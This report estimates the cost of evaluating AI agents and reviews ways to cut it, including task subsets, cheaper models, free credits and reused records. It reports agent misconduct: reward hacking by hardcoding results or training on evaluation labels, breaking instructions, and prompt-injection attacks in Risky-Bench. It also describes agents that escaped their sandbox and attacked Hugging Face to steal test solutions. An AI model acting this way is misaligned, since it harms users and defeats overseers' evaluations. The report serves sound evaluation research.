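An earlier range of 30% to 75% still circulates. It appears in a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, and comes from a faulty formula that scored any task with differing outcomes as zero. Those percentages are the share of tasks on which all five attempts had the same outcome.

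HAL's single runs cannot show whether an agent would repeat its successes. This helps explain why Kapoor and colleagues paused the leaderboard to work on reliability. The blog post compares a single benchmark run to testing a car once in perfect weather.

Hugging Face estimates that eight runs per configuration would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000 at 2025 prices. Eight runs would let HAL report pass^8 and make comparisons on its fixed tasks up to 2.8 times as precise, but would improve estimates of general ability less. The reliability study limited its cost by using two benchmarks instead of nine. Its first version took about 500 benchmark runs, which would cost roughly $40,000 at HAL's median prices for those two benchmarks.

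### Rare behaviour

Safety evaluators often look for behaviour that an agent shows only occasionally, such as deleting data without permission. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. With five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks, or 130 attempts per model, evaluators would have about a 27% chance of never seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts.

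If a behaviour occurs independently in a share r of attempts, the chance of seeing none in N attempts is (1 − r)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/N, the largest rate reasonably compatible with zero occurrences. Seeing none in 300 attempts therefore bounds the rate at about 1%. For a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 attempts, about 3,000 attempts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 300 attempts give a 26% chance.

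The last column below uses the $90 that one research task cost with Claude Opus 4.7, before any caching discount.

| Aim | Attempts | At $8 each | At $90 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound a rate at 1%, if the behaviour never occurs | 300 | $2,400 | $27,000 |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | 3,000 | $24,000 | $270,000 |
| Have an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate | 2,300 per agent | $18,400 per agent | $207,000 per agent |

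Rare behaviour can strongly affect a result. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, 10 of 312 attempts broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the labelled evaluation file. These attempts produced the seven highest scores. At that rate, a team making three attempts would have a 9% chance of seeing a violation, and if one occurred, it would probably look like the best result.

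The bound of 3/N also depends on how evaluators spread the attempts across tasks. Suppose an agent always misbehaves on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. One attempt at each of 300 tasks would miss the misbehavior 5% of the time, while 30 attempts at each of 10 tasks would miss it 90% of the time. Both designs cost the same, and when they miss the misbehavior, both report zero incidents in 300 attempts.

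Published results of 0% are often hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined examples from developers' reports. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each. A Google report counted a task as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reported 0% does not bound the true rate unless the number of attempts is also given.

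For dangerous abilities, evaluators can sometimes learn more from fewer attempts by dividing a long task into milestones and starting the agent at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what evaluators can conclude if every attempt fails. With ten failed attempts at each of four milestones, they can say with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 milestone attempts, provided that every failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. The calculation also makes two assumptions that the test doesn't check: that no other route to the goal exists, and that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test.

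Tests without failures are evidence only about the behaviour that the evaluators were looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next attempt will reveal a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. Evaluators can check this bound after every attempt and stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary 95% bound loses its guarantee when evaluators do this, because each extra look is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. With the paper's method, evaluators can safely stop early when new kinds of failure have become rare, but only if the tests resemble real use or there is a known correction for the difference.

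## How university groups cut the bill

Most university groups cannot pay for thousands of attempts at $8 each, so they run fewer tasks, test fewer or cheaper models, and make fewer or shorter attempts. Some accept free credits from model providers or reuse records that others have paid for. Most of these measures limit what a group can conclude from its results.

### Fewer tasks

HAL's software results come from SWE-bench Verified Mini, which contains 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. HAL's median run on it cost $163, so a run on the full set would have cost about $1,600 at the same price per task. Fifty tasks are too few to separate agents whose scores differ by a few points. Kapoor and colleagues list the small set among HAL's limitations and plan to move to the full one.

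The full set may now be affordable. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) tested 13 mostly newer agents and report a median cost of $225 per agent to attempt all 500 faults. That is $0.45 per fault, compared with $3.26 in HAL. Part of the gap arises because HAL counted cached input at full price in its main coding scaffold.

Ndzomga proposes choosing tasks by their difficulty for earlier agents:

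1. Collect the task-by-task results of agents that have already run the whole benchmark.
2. Calculate the share of those agents that solved each task.
3. Keep the tasks that between 30% and 70% of them solved.
4. Run new agents on those tasks only, and rank them by their average score.
5. Run the whole benchmark occasionally to check that the rankings still agree.

The method is based on item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. In its simplest model, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 at p = 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.05 at 95%. A task that nearly every agent solves therefore gives little information about which agent is better, but the evaluator still has to pay to run it.

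The table shows the results for seven benchmarks. The rank correlation measures how closely agents' ranking on the subset matches their ranking on the full benchmark when the tasks for later agents are chosen using earlier ones. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which Asgari and colleagues kept a fifth of the tasks and compared each agent's raw score on them with its score on the full benchmark.

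| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Median saving per run | Rank correlation | Score error, mid-difficulty fifth | Score error, random fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | $70 | 0.97 | 5.0 points | 5.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 21 of 50 | $95 | 0.97 | 21.5 | 10.6 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 93 of 307 | $39 | 0.95 | 12.3 | 4.2 |
| τ-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | $10 | 0.95 | 7.9 | 10.8 |
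| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | $44 | 0.90 | 31.1 | 9.3 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | $189 | 0.93 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | not available | 0.98 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Tasks differ in cost, but these savings are calculated as if they all cost the same. On SWE-bench Verified, Asgari and colleagues found that running a fifth of the tasks cost $63 when they were chosen for medium difficulty and $45 when they were chosen at random. Most of their agents solve most of the tasks in that benchmark, so its medium-difficulty tasks are harder than average. On a benchmark that agents mostly fail, such as CORE-Bench Hard, medium-difficulty tasks are easier than average and may cost less.

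The rank correlations probably overstate how well the method works, because the tasks in the subset also count towards the full score. Both scores also come from the same attempts, so a lucky success raises both. Random subsets of the same size have the same advantage and sometimes do about as well. On Terminal-Bench, both methods average 0.98 across Ndzomga's tests. On Online Mind2Web, mid-difficulty tasks average 0.92 and random ones 0.81, with the worst random draw at 0.54.

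When Ndzomga tested agents with a scaffold that hadn't been used to choose the tasks, even the best selection method for each benchmark put about one in ten pairs of agents in the wrong order on average. Most of these pairs probably had similar scores, and those are often the agents that researchers most want to tell apart.

Ndzomga's method also needs results from about five to ten agents on the full benchmark before its choice of tasks becomes reliable, and from about 15 before the choice is stable. A leaderboard with regular submissions can supply these results, but a group that introduces a new benchmark and tests six models on it cannot. The selected tasks can also become outdated when a much better model solves most of them, and Ndzomga could check for this over only three and a half months. The method did not work on SciCode because only four of its 65 tasks fell within the 30–70%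 range.

### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

Ndzomga's filter reduces the number of tasks by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Researchers have cut question-and-answer benchmarks much further. Hugging Face describes reductions in computation by a factor of 100 to 200, with nearly the same ranking of models. In one case, 100 questions replaced the 14,000 in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, with an error of about 2%.

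Much of the difference comes from how many tasks the full benchmark has. The precision of an average score depends mainly on how many tasks remain, not on the share removed. A subset of 100 items is less than 1% of MMLU but a third of Online Mind2Web. Five of the eight benchmarks that Ndzomga studied had fewer than 100 tasks to begin with.

Agent tasks also duplicate one another less. If the same agents solved tasks A and B, an evaluator could drop one task without losing information. But the average correlation between the results of two tasks was only 0.03 to 0.30 in Ndzomga's data. Some of this apparent independence is noise, since most agents attempted each task only once. A subset that works for one scaffold may also work less well for another.

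### Scores, failures and rare failures

A subset can preserve a ranking while getting every score wrong. Suppose that an agent's full score y is related to its subset score x by

*y = αx + β*

with the same α and β for all agents. As long as α is positive, the order stays the same, whatever the values of α and β. The scores match only if α is 1 and β is 0.

On CORE-Bench Hard, the median agent fails 77% of the tasks but does much better on the subset, which contains tasks that about half of all agents solve. Its subset score is 31 points too high in the table, even though the subset ranks the agents nearly correctly. Ndzomga therefore advises against publishing raw subset scores and suggests using regression to predict the full score. The prediction worked well when only one agent was new (R² of 0.90, where 1 is perfect) but less well with unfamiliar scaffolds (0.65).

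Asgari and colleagues looked for subsets of tasks that would estimate an agent's score on the full benchmark. They applied 14 selection methods to published results from ten benchmarks, without running any agents. The most successful method, Category Partition, groups tasks by features such as topic, length and code project, then takes one task from each group in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the cost from $225 to $47 and estimated the success rate to within 0.8 points.

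Over all 13 agents on that benchmark, the median error was 1.8 points with Category Partition and 3.3 with random tasks. This is weaker evidence than 13 agents would suggest, because the method picks the same 100 tasks for every agent, so a lucky choice lowers the error for all of them. Category Partition did better than random selection on seven of the ten benchmarks, but on USACO its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random tasks. A random sample is the safer default for estimating a score because the evaluator can calculate its likely error in advance.

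Other groups want to find failures so that they can study them. Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate each task's difficulty, then used published results to count how many of the hardest-rated tasks each agent had failed. Choosing tasks this way took fewer attempts to find each failure than random selection, but saved little or no money. On SWE-bench Verified, it found 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with 27 for random tasks, but the harder tasks were more expensive to run, at $80 instead of $45. That is 0.66 failures per dollar compared with 0.61, not counting the cost of the ratings. On the multilingual version of the benchmark, it found 0.43 failures per dollar, compared with 0.51 for random selection.

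A failure in that study is an unsolved task. Safety evaluators often look for something rarer, such as an agent that leaks a password, and a task's past success rate doesn't show whether it will provoke that behavior. Suppose an agent leaks a password on 3 of 300 tasks, a rate of 1%, and a filter keeps 95 of the tasks. If the filter is no more likely to keep those three than any others, it has a 32% chance of dropping all three, which would make the measured rate zero. If it keeps all three, the measured rate is 3.2%. The agent could rank the same on solving tasks in both cases.

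The filter may also be biased. Kapoor and colleagues found agents writing plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass tests. If agents do this mostly on tasks they can't solve, a filter that removes the hardest tasks will make them look more honest than they are. It will also remove the tasks on which a new dangerous ability would probably first appear. Removing the hardest tasks makes sense for ranking agents, because Ndzomga found that those tasks alone ranked agents poorly (0.64), but they may be the most important ones for a safety evaluator to keep.

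### Fewer models, or cheaper ones

HAL tested Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because the team estimated that testing Opus would cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole project. The estimate probably covers several runs, since HAL used two scaffolds on that benchmark and tested Opus at two reasoning settings on others. If it covers all four combinations, each run would cost $5,000, about three times as much as the most expensive run that Ndzomga records on that benchmark.

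Because of the omission, it is unclear whether Opus 4.1 would have led on web tasks. Average scores are also harder to compare, since an average for Opus covers eight benchmarks and one for GPT-5 covers nine. HAL's costs also look lower than they would if the most expensive model had been included on the most expensive benchmark.

Smaller commercial models and open-weight models can cost far less. In *Agent in a Bottle*, a study led from the University of Tübingen, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of product listings or documents to label. The budget was too small for the agent's model to read them all, so the agent had to build something cheaper, such as a short program or a small model. An average attempt cost $29.02 with Claude Opus 5 and $0.81 with GLM 5.3 Flash. The main experiment tested ten models in 60 attempts, which cost about $480 in total. The ten did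 not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which Tang and colleagues tested on Video2World the same month. Sonthalia and colleagues give no reason for leaving them out but plan to add more models.

The cheap model, GLM 5.3 Flash, did almost as well as Opus 5, scoring 0.39 to its 0.42 on a scale from 0 for uninformative answers to 1 for perfect ones. A cheap model may be enough to show that some agent can do a task, but its results are a poor guide to how another model would do. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 when extracting product details from one listing at a time, but as agents on the same task they scored 0.41 and 0.15. Across all three tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.06, while Terra, from the same company and generation, scored 0.32.

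It is less risky to use a cheap model only for trial runs of the experiment. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to find faults in the procedure and Claude Opus 4.8 for every reported result. The total cost, including trial runs, was $138.76, under a limit of $160 set in advance. The 43,074 calls to Opus were affordable because they were short, with about 390 input tokens each. Doing trial runs on a cheaper model doesn't affect the conclusions, but it saves money only on the preparation.

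Open-weight models are cheapest when another company hosts them. In *CFAgentBench*, five attempts at each of 40 construction-finance tasks cost between $0.78 and $2.98 per open-weight model through a paid API. Running such a model on rented hardware can cost much more. Hugging Face charges $2.50 an hour for an H100, or $20 an hour for eight. A group that needed eight to host its model would have to finish all 200 attempts in about nine minutes to match the highest API cost of $2.98.

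Hosting an open-weight model makes more sense for a group that has access to a university cluster or needs the model to stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, a hosting company, replaced DeepSeek R1 with an updated version the day the update came out but kept the old name. By default, the reseller OpenRouter could send one call to a copy of a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next to an 8-bit copy. An evaluator who hosts the model avoids both problems. But even reproducible results from open-weight models can't show what the leading closed models would do.

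### Fewer repeats and shorter attempts

Kapoor and colleagues say they ran most HAL configurations only once because of cost. Sonthalia and colleagues ran each model twice on each task, but the average of two attempts can still mislead. Opus 5 averaged 0.71 at detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One attempt scored about 0.93, so the other must have scored about 0.50, the same score an agent gets for delivering nothing. Two attempts are too few to tell how often Opus 5 would fail this way.

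In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) limited both the number of attempts and the cost of each. They removed the new method from five recent machine-learning papers and asked agents to invent one that beat the remaining baselines. Each agent had three attempts per paper, with limits such as $10 of API spending and 12 hours on one graphics processor. At $10 to $20 per attempt, the API charges for all 15 attempts come to $150 to $300. If each attempt used the maximum of 24 hours, the hardware would add $540 at Hugging Face's rate of $1.50 an hour.

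The GPT-5 agent beat the baselines in one of its 15 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%. The time limit probably had little effect on the agent's results, because its performance levelled off after about nine hours.

Cost also shaped the choice of papers. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers and kept only those that met certain conditions, such as having public code and experiments that needed at most 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The results are therefore weak evidence of how agents would handle research that needs a large cluster.

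Low budgets are common in this kind of work. Garikaparthi and colleagues list budgets of about $2 for MLRC-Bench, $4 for CORE-Bench and $5 for MLAgentBench, which all test agents on machine-learning or research code, but $123 for METR's RE-Bench and $466 for OpenAI's PaperBench.

A dollar limit favours cheap models. At the September 2026 prices that Sonthalia and colleagues list, $10 buys 2 million new input tokens from Opus 5 and 67 million from GLM 5.3 Flash. A dollar limit is fair if the aim is to find the best agent for $10, but a token limit is fairer for comparing what the models can do. With a token limit, the evaluator's bill varies widely from model to model.

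Setting a step limit is simpler and can save a lot of money. Ye and colleagues spent $11,364 developing Proof of Time. For some of the models they tested, token use grew faster than the message limit, so halving the limit could save more than half the tokens. But a lower limit can reduce the score. *SCUBA* (2025), a Salesforce benchmark of business software tasks, compared limits of $0.50 and $1 per task, and every agent solved more tasks with the higher limit.

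Sonthalia and colleagues limited each attempt to 5 million tokens, counting each output token as two and each cached token as a tenth. The limit ended 21 of the 60 attempts, eight of them before the agent had delivered a complete set of answers. To check how much the limit had affected the results, they repeated only those 21 attempts without enforcing it. Opus 5's score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score for extracting product details rose from 0.18 to 0.39. On a third task, judging whether a product matched a search, Sol still scored only about half as high as when it answered one item at a time.

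Other groups could copy this check, which needs only a third as many attempts as repeating the whole experiment. But it tends to exaggerate the effect of the limit, because the repeated attempts include the ones that went worst, and some of those would have gone better the second time even with the limit in place.

Evaluators can also drop part of the task. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench, called Code-Dev, in which agents write the code to reproduce a paper but the benchmark doesn't run it. According to Hugging Face, this halves the cost of the agent to about $4,000 and reduces grading from $66 to $10 per paper. However, Code-Dev can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results, which PaperBench was designed to test.

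### Free credits and what they cost

Model providers sometimes give evaluators free credits. OpenAI gave HAL credits to test OpenAI's models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge these credits but don't state their value. HAL also received funding from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton.

Some gifts of API credits are far larger than a university's whole evaluation budget. In March 2026, an attacker stole one of METR's API keys and used about $600,000 of free credits in three weeks, 15 times the cost of HAL (METR, 2026). A METR researcher had been running agents on a machine that a faulty login check left open to the internet, and the attacker got the key by asking one of the agents for it.

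The theft was harder to notice because the credits were free. METR had no bill to limit its use, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on a key with free credits. Staff were also used to heavy use and to false error messages from providers. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. The $600,000 is the list price of what the attacker used, so it doesn't show how much METR normally uses.

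Free credits also make an evaluator depend on the company it evaluates. An evaluator who needs more credits next year has a reason to avoid offending the company, which can stop giving them. Even without pressure, credits for one company's models can change which models a group tests. HAL had credits from OpenAI, and it left out Anthropic's Opus 4.1 for lack of money. The model's price is enough to explain that decision, but similar credits from Anthropic might have changed it.

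There is no sign that the credits affected HAL's scores. OpenAI's models did well on its accuracy-cost frontiers, but HAL calculated costs from list prices, and GPT-5's were far lower than Opus 4.1's. HAL also published its records, so others can check the results. Evaluators who accept credits can reduce suspicion by also publishing their records and disclosing the credits' value and any conditions.

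Companies can also influence evaluators less directly. Before publishing its account of the theft, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response. The account covered a security incident, not an evaluation result, but the changes show how closely METR and these companies work together.

Paying customers also depend on providers. Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic by default limited even its highest-tier customers to spending $5,000 a month, so larger evaluations needed special approval. Running many agents in parallel also exceeded every provider's rate limits, so evaluators had to slow down or negotiate.

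### Reusing old records

University groups can save money by reusing results from attempts that others have already paid for. HAL published the records of all its attempts. Ndzomga, and separately Asgari and colleagues, used HAL's results to study how to choose tasks without running any agents. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) used stored results and costs to simulate a group with only 1% to 25% of the money needed for a full comparison. Each simulated purchase revealed how one agent had done on one task and what the attempt had cost. The study could then test which ways of spending the money would have led to a good choice of agent.

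Researchers can also use old records to study questions that nobody had in mind when the agents ran. HAL's team used a language model to search 1,634 records from three benchmarks for specific behaviours. In eight cases, an agent had found the answer to a web research task online, in the benchmark's published data or in a paper. On two of the benchmarks, agents had broken an explicit instruction in over 60% of the tasks they failed. The team found the leaked examples in HAL's customer-service scaffold through a similar search, after spending about $1,000 on the affected runs. A university group could search the same records for other behaviours and pay only for the model that reads them.

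Records can't show what would have happened under different conditions. Kapoor and colleagues could see where an agent made an error, but not whether the agent would have succeeded otherwise. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the task at that point, correct the error and let the agent continue, which they could not afford. Records from 2025 also can't show how a 2026 model behaves, or how the same model would have behaved with a longer limit or a different prompt. Researchers studying rare behaviour in these records are limited to the number of attempts the original team made.

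Many published results are too sparse to reuse. A paper or leaderboard may give only one accuracy figure per agent, and any task-by-task results may be scattered over many files. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish a single table with one row for each agent and task, giving the model, scaffold, date and outcome. That would be enough to choose a subset of tasks or compare two agents on the same tasks, but studying how agents behave requires the full record of each attempt.

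The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project offers a shared format for evaluation results, with tools that check files and convert the output of common evaluation programs, such as AISI's Inspect. By April 2026, dozens of contributors had added results to its public collection. According to Hugging Face's article, using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. This looks too optimistic for agent benchmarks, because using a result twice halves its cost per use, while Ndzomga's filter removes a median of 58% of tasks. But a group can do both, and reusing a full record doesn't require dropping any tasks.

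Sharing records may put more benchmark answers online, where agents with web access have already found some. Teams therefore need to keep the answers in those records out of reach of future agents.

A group can save money by keeping its records, even if it never shares them. The study with the $160 limit stored the result of every API call in a database. When its computer had to be replaced halfway through, the new one recovered all the completed work from the database at no cost.

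## What agent safety tests cost and which models they cover

A safety benchmark gives an agent an opportunity to cause harm and records whether it does. The user may ask for something harmful, an attacker may have hidden an instruction in a web page, or the agent may break a rule while doing an ordinary job. Testing one model costs from tens of dollars to a few thousand when attempts are short, but searching for rare misconduct in long tasks can cost more than $100,000.

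### The bill for Risky-Bench

In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that order food, book restaurants and arrange travel. They took ordinary tasks from an existing simulator, used GPT-4.1 to add an attack to each, and had people screen the results. The final 750 tasks are divided equally among five routes of attack: the user's request, shop listings, the agent's memory, its tool outputs and its system prompt. In one task, a user with a mango allergy wants a birthday cake, and a shop listing contains an instruction to ignore the allergy. In another, the ordering tool returns a false error message that the account is frozen and can be unfrozen by paying for someone else's order.

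Between about 25% and 60% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. On the delivery tasks, a reminder of the safety rules cut the average success rate of attacks through the user's request from 20.3% to 4.6%, but attacks through tool replies still succeeded 45.3% of the time.

The paper estimates that each of the seven models made about 1,000 attempts of 20 turns, using about 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens, and that the total cost was about $1,500. The paper's costs don't match its own token estimates and prices. For GPT-4.1, 100 million input tokens at $1.75 per million and 50 million output tokens at $14 per million would cost $875, but the paper's figure is $400.

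| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Calculated cost | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | $200 | $250 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $875 | $400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $1,050 | $500 |
| Qwen-Plus | $0.40 | $1.20 | $100 | $100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.28 | $0.42 | $49 | $50 |
| Kimi-K2 | $0.14 | $2.30 | $129 | $150 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | $0.11 | $0.29 | $26 | $50 |
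| Total | | | about $2,430 | $1,500 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the prices for those two look wrong. The GPT-4.1 prices are the ones Chen and colleagues list for GPT-5.2. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1 at $2 for input and $8 for output, and Anthropic introduced Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5. At those prices, the seven models would cost about $1,450 in total. So the stated total may be roughly right and the price table wrong, although the separate figures for the two models still wouldn't match.

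The token estimates aren't very consistent with each other either. Fifty million output tokens over 1,000 attempts of 20 turns is 2,500 tokens per turn. If the scaffold resent all that output, the input would far exceed the estimated 100,000 tokens per attempt. By the formula in the first section, an input of 100,000 tokens over 20 turns allows the history to grow by at most 526 tokens per turn, even with no instructions. A scaffold that discards reasoning could explain the gap for some models, but GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, so its true token counts were probably quite different from the estimate.

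The cost estimate also seems to leave out about 4,750 attempts beyond the 7,000 it counts. It includes 1,000 attempts per model, made up of 750 main attempts and 250 with the safety reminder. But Zheng and colleagues also repeated the 250 delivery tasks with a different simulated user, and tested four models both with and without reasoning.

The paper also doesn't itemise the cost of the simulated user or the judge, both normally GPT-4.1. If the simulated user processed half as much input as the agent, that input alone would add about $600 over 7,000 attempts at the paper's price. Human annotators also spent about 45 hours checking the judge's verdicts on 1,750 records, which would cost $900 at $20 an hour.

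None of this affects the safety results, but it makes the $1,500 a poor basis for another group's budget. Logged token counts for each model, with the simulated user and the judge listed separately, would have been much more useful than rounded estimates.

### Which models Risky-Bench tested

Most of the seven models were cheap. Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest line, and Gemini 3 Flash to one of Google's cheaper lines. The paper describes Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Doubao-Seed-1.8 as open-source.

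Zheng and colleagues used a more powerful model, Claude Opus 4.6, but only as a second judge and an alternative simulated user. At the prices in the earlier 100-step example, $5 for input and $25 for output, 1,000 attempts with such a model would cost $1,750. Testing one such model as an agent would have more than doubled the stated bill.

Reasoning settings also affect the cost and the result. With reasoning switched on, attacks through the system prompt succeeded more often against all four models in all three domains, by up to 42 percentage points. False-memory attacks succeeded 8 points less often against Claude Haiku 4.5, but more often against Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. An evaluator who switches reasoning off to save money could therefore make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is.

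The choice of simulated user may also affect the results. The paper reports that the models' ranking on delivery tasks stayed the same when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 as the user, but its figures show that GPT-4.1 fell from fourth safest agent to sixth of the seven, as its overall rate of successful attacks rose from 48.8% to 54.4%. With 250 tasks per model, each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the change could easily be chance. Testing whether the simulated user matters would take more attempts, each with the extra cost of a second model.

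### Benchmarks with short attempts

*Risky-Bench* gives the sizes of several earlier safety benchmarks. AgentHarm (2024) contains explicitly malicious requests in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. Agent-SafetyBench (2024) covers eight categories of risk in 349 simulated environments. SafeArena (2025) gives agents tasks that involve misusing websites. The table below also includes the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used to measure reliability and safety.

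These five benchmarks are examples with known sizes, not a representative sample of the field. To make them comparable, the costs in the table are based on an assumed 100,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens per attempt, as in the *Risky-Bench* estimate. Each attempt then costs $0.20 with Gemini 3 Flash and $1.75 with a model priced at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Neither cost column comes from the benchmarks' own papers.

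| Test | Risk | Attempts per model | Cost with Gemini 3 Flash | Cost at $5 and $25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | explicitly harmful requests | 110 | $22 | $193 |
| τ-bench Airline, Rabanser and colleagues | unsafe actions in customer service | 130 | $26 | $228 |
| SafeArena | deliberate misuse of websites | 500 | $100 | $875 |
| Risky-Bench | attacks on everyday assistants | 750 | $150 | $1,313 |
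| Agent-SafetyBench | eight categories of risk | 2,000 | $400 | $3,500 |

The airline test makes five attempts at each task, and the other rows assume one.

Real costs will differ from those in the table because attempts vary in length. SafeArena probably costs more than the table shows, since web pages contain a lot of text. AgentHarm may be much cheaper for a cautious model, because an agent that refuses a harmful request in its first reply uses a small fraction of the tokens in a 20-turn attempt.

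Small benchmarks like these are affordable to run even on expensive models. AgentHarm found that frontier models complied with many harmful requests, and SafeArena found that leading agents completed over 30% of such requests, according to Zheng and colleagues.

Testing an injected instruction once is cheap, but the result is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a determined attacker, because the agent may ignore one wording and follow another. Trying ten wordings of every attack in Risky-Bench would raise the cost for the more expensive model from $1,313 to about $13,100. A fixed benchmark of any size also can't reproduce an attacker who sees the agent's replies and adapts the next attempt.

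### Late, rare and collective misconduct

Testing for other risks requires longer attempts, more attempts, or several agents at once. The estimates below for long tasks use the cached prices and step sizes of the 100-step example, including the 2,000 reasoning tokens per step. The estimates for short attempts use the $1.75 figure above.

| What the test looks for | Assumed test | Cost per attempt | Total |
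|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests or injected instructions | 750 attempts of 20 turns | $1.75 | $1,300 |
| Misconduct late in a long task | 100 attempts of 200 steps | $35 | $3,500 |
| Rare misconduct in short tasks | 3,000 attempts of 20 turns | $1.75 | $5,250 |
| Misconduct in a group of agents | 100 groups of ten agents, 100 steps each | $179 | $17,900 |
| Rare misconduct in long tasks | 3,000 attempts of 200 steps | $35 | $106,000 |

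These totals leave out judges, simulated users, cache-writing charges and hardware. They also assume that the evaluator has already built the tasks.

Misconduct that occurs late in an attempt is expensive to detect because the evaluator has to pay for every step before it. In a 200-step attempt, the first 50 steps cost $5.09 and the last 50 cost $12.55. Stopping all 100 attempts at step 50 would cut the bill from about $3,500 to $509, but the test would miss any later misconduct.

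A cheaper design is to save the history and the state of the task at step 150, then start several attempts from there. Each attempt would cost about $14 instead of $35, even if the provider charged full price to process the saved history. But because all the attempts would share the same first 150 steps, they could show how an agent behaves in that situation but not how often agents get into it.

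OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it is still expanding its tests of longer interactions, and that newer models are better at recognising artificial test environments. Testers may therefore have to rebuild a convincing environment for each new generation of models, a recurring cost that API bills don't include.

The cost of testing for rare behaviour depends mainly on the number of attempts. The table assumes 3,000 attempts, the number calculated earlier for misconduct that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

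When the behaviour is rare, the judge's errors can also outnumber the real cases. In Risky-Bench, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 3.4% of verdicts. At that rate, two judges would disagree on about 100 of 3,000 attempts, of which only about three would contain real misconduct. The disagreement rate might be lower when most attempts are plainly harmless, but even a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of clean attempts would produce about 30 false alarms. Someone would have to read the flagged records. Risky-Bench needed about a minute and a half of annotator labour per record, and a 200-step record would take much longer.

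Groups of agents cost more than the same number of agents working alone because the agents read one another's messages. Suppose N agents each take n steps. S is the number of opening tokens for each agent, a is the number of tokens that its own step adds to its history, and m is the length of each message it receives from another agent. If every agent sends a message to all the others at every step, then:

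*total input = N × [n × S + (a + (N − 1) × m) × n(n − 1)/2]*

The message term includes the factor N × (N − 1), so it rises roughly with the square of the number of agents. With 200-token messages, ten agents taking 100 steps each cost $179, instead of $126 if they worked separately. A hundred agents would cost about $7,000 instead of $1,260, and each agent's history would exceed 2 million tokens, so in practice the scaffold would have to summarise the messages or deliver only some of them.

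When a test measures whether agents coordinate, a group of ten agents also counts as only one observation, because agents that have talked to one another are not independent. An evaluator who wants 100 independent observations needs 100 groups.

Testing a single agent and scripting the other agents' messages would be cheaper. OpenAI tests whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, and an evaluator could write such requests in advance. This would cost about as much as testing an injected instruction. The test could show that an agent obeys an unauthorised request, but not whether a group of agents would come up with such a request themselves.

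### What METR's incident investigation cost

In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face over several days. Hundreds of agents eventually joined in, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents were trying to steal test solutions instead of solving their assigned tasks.

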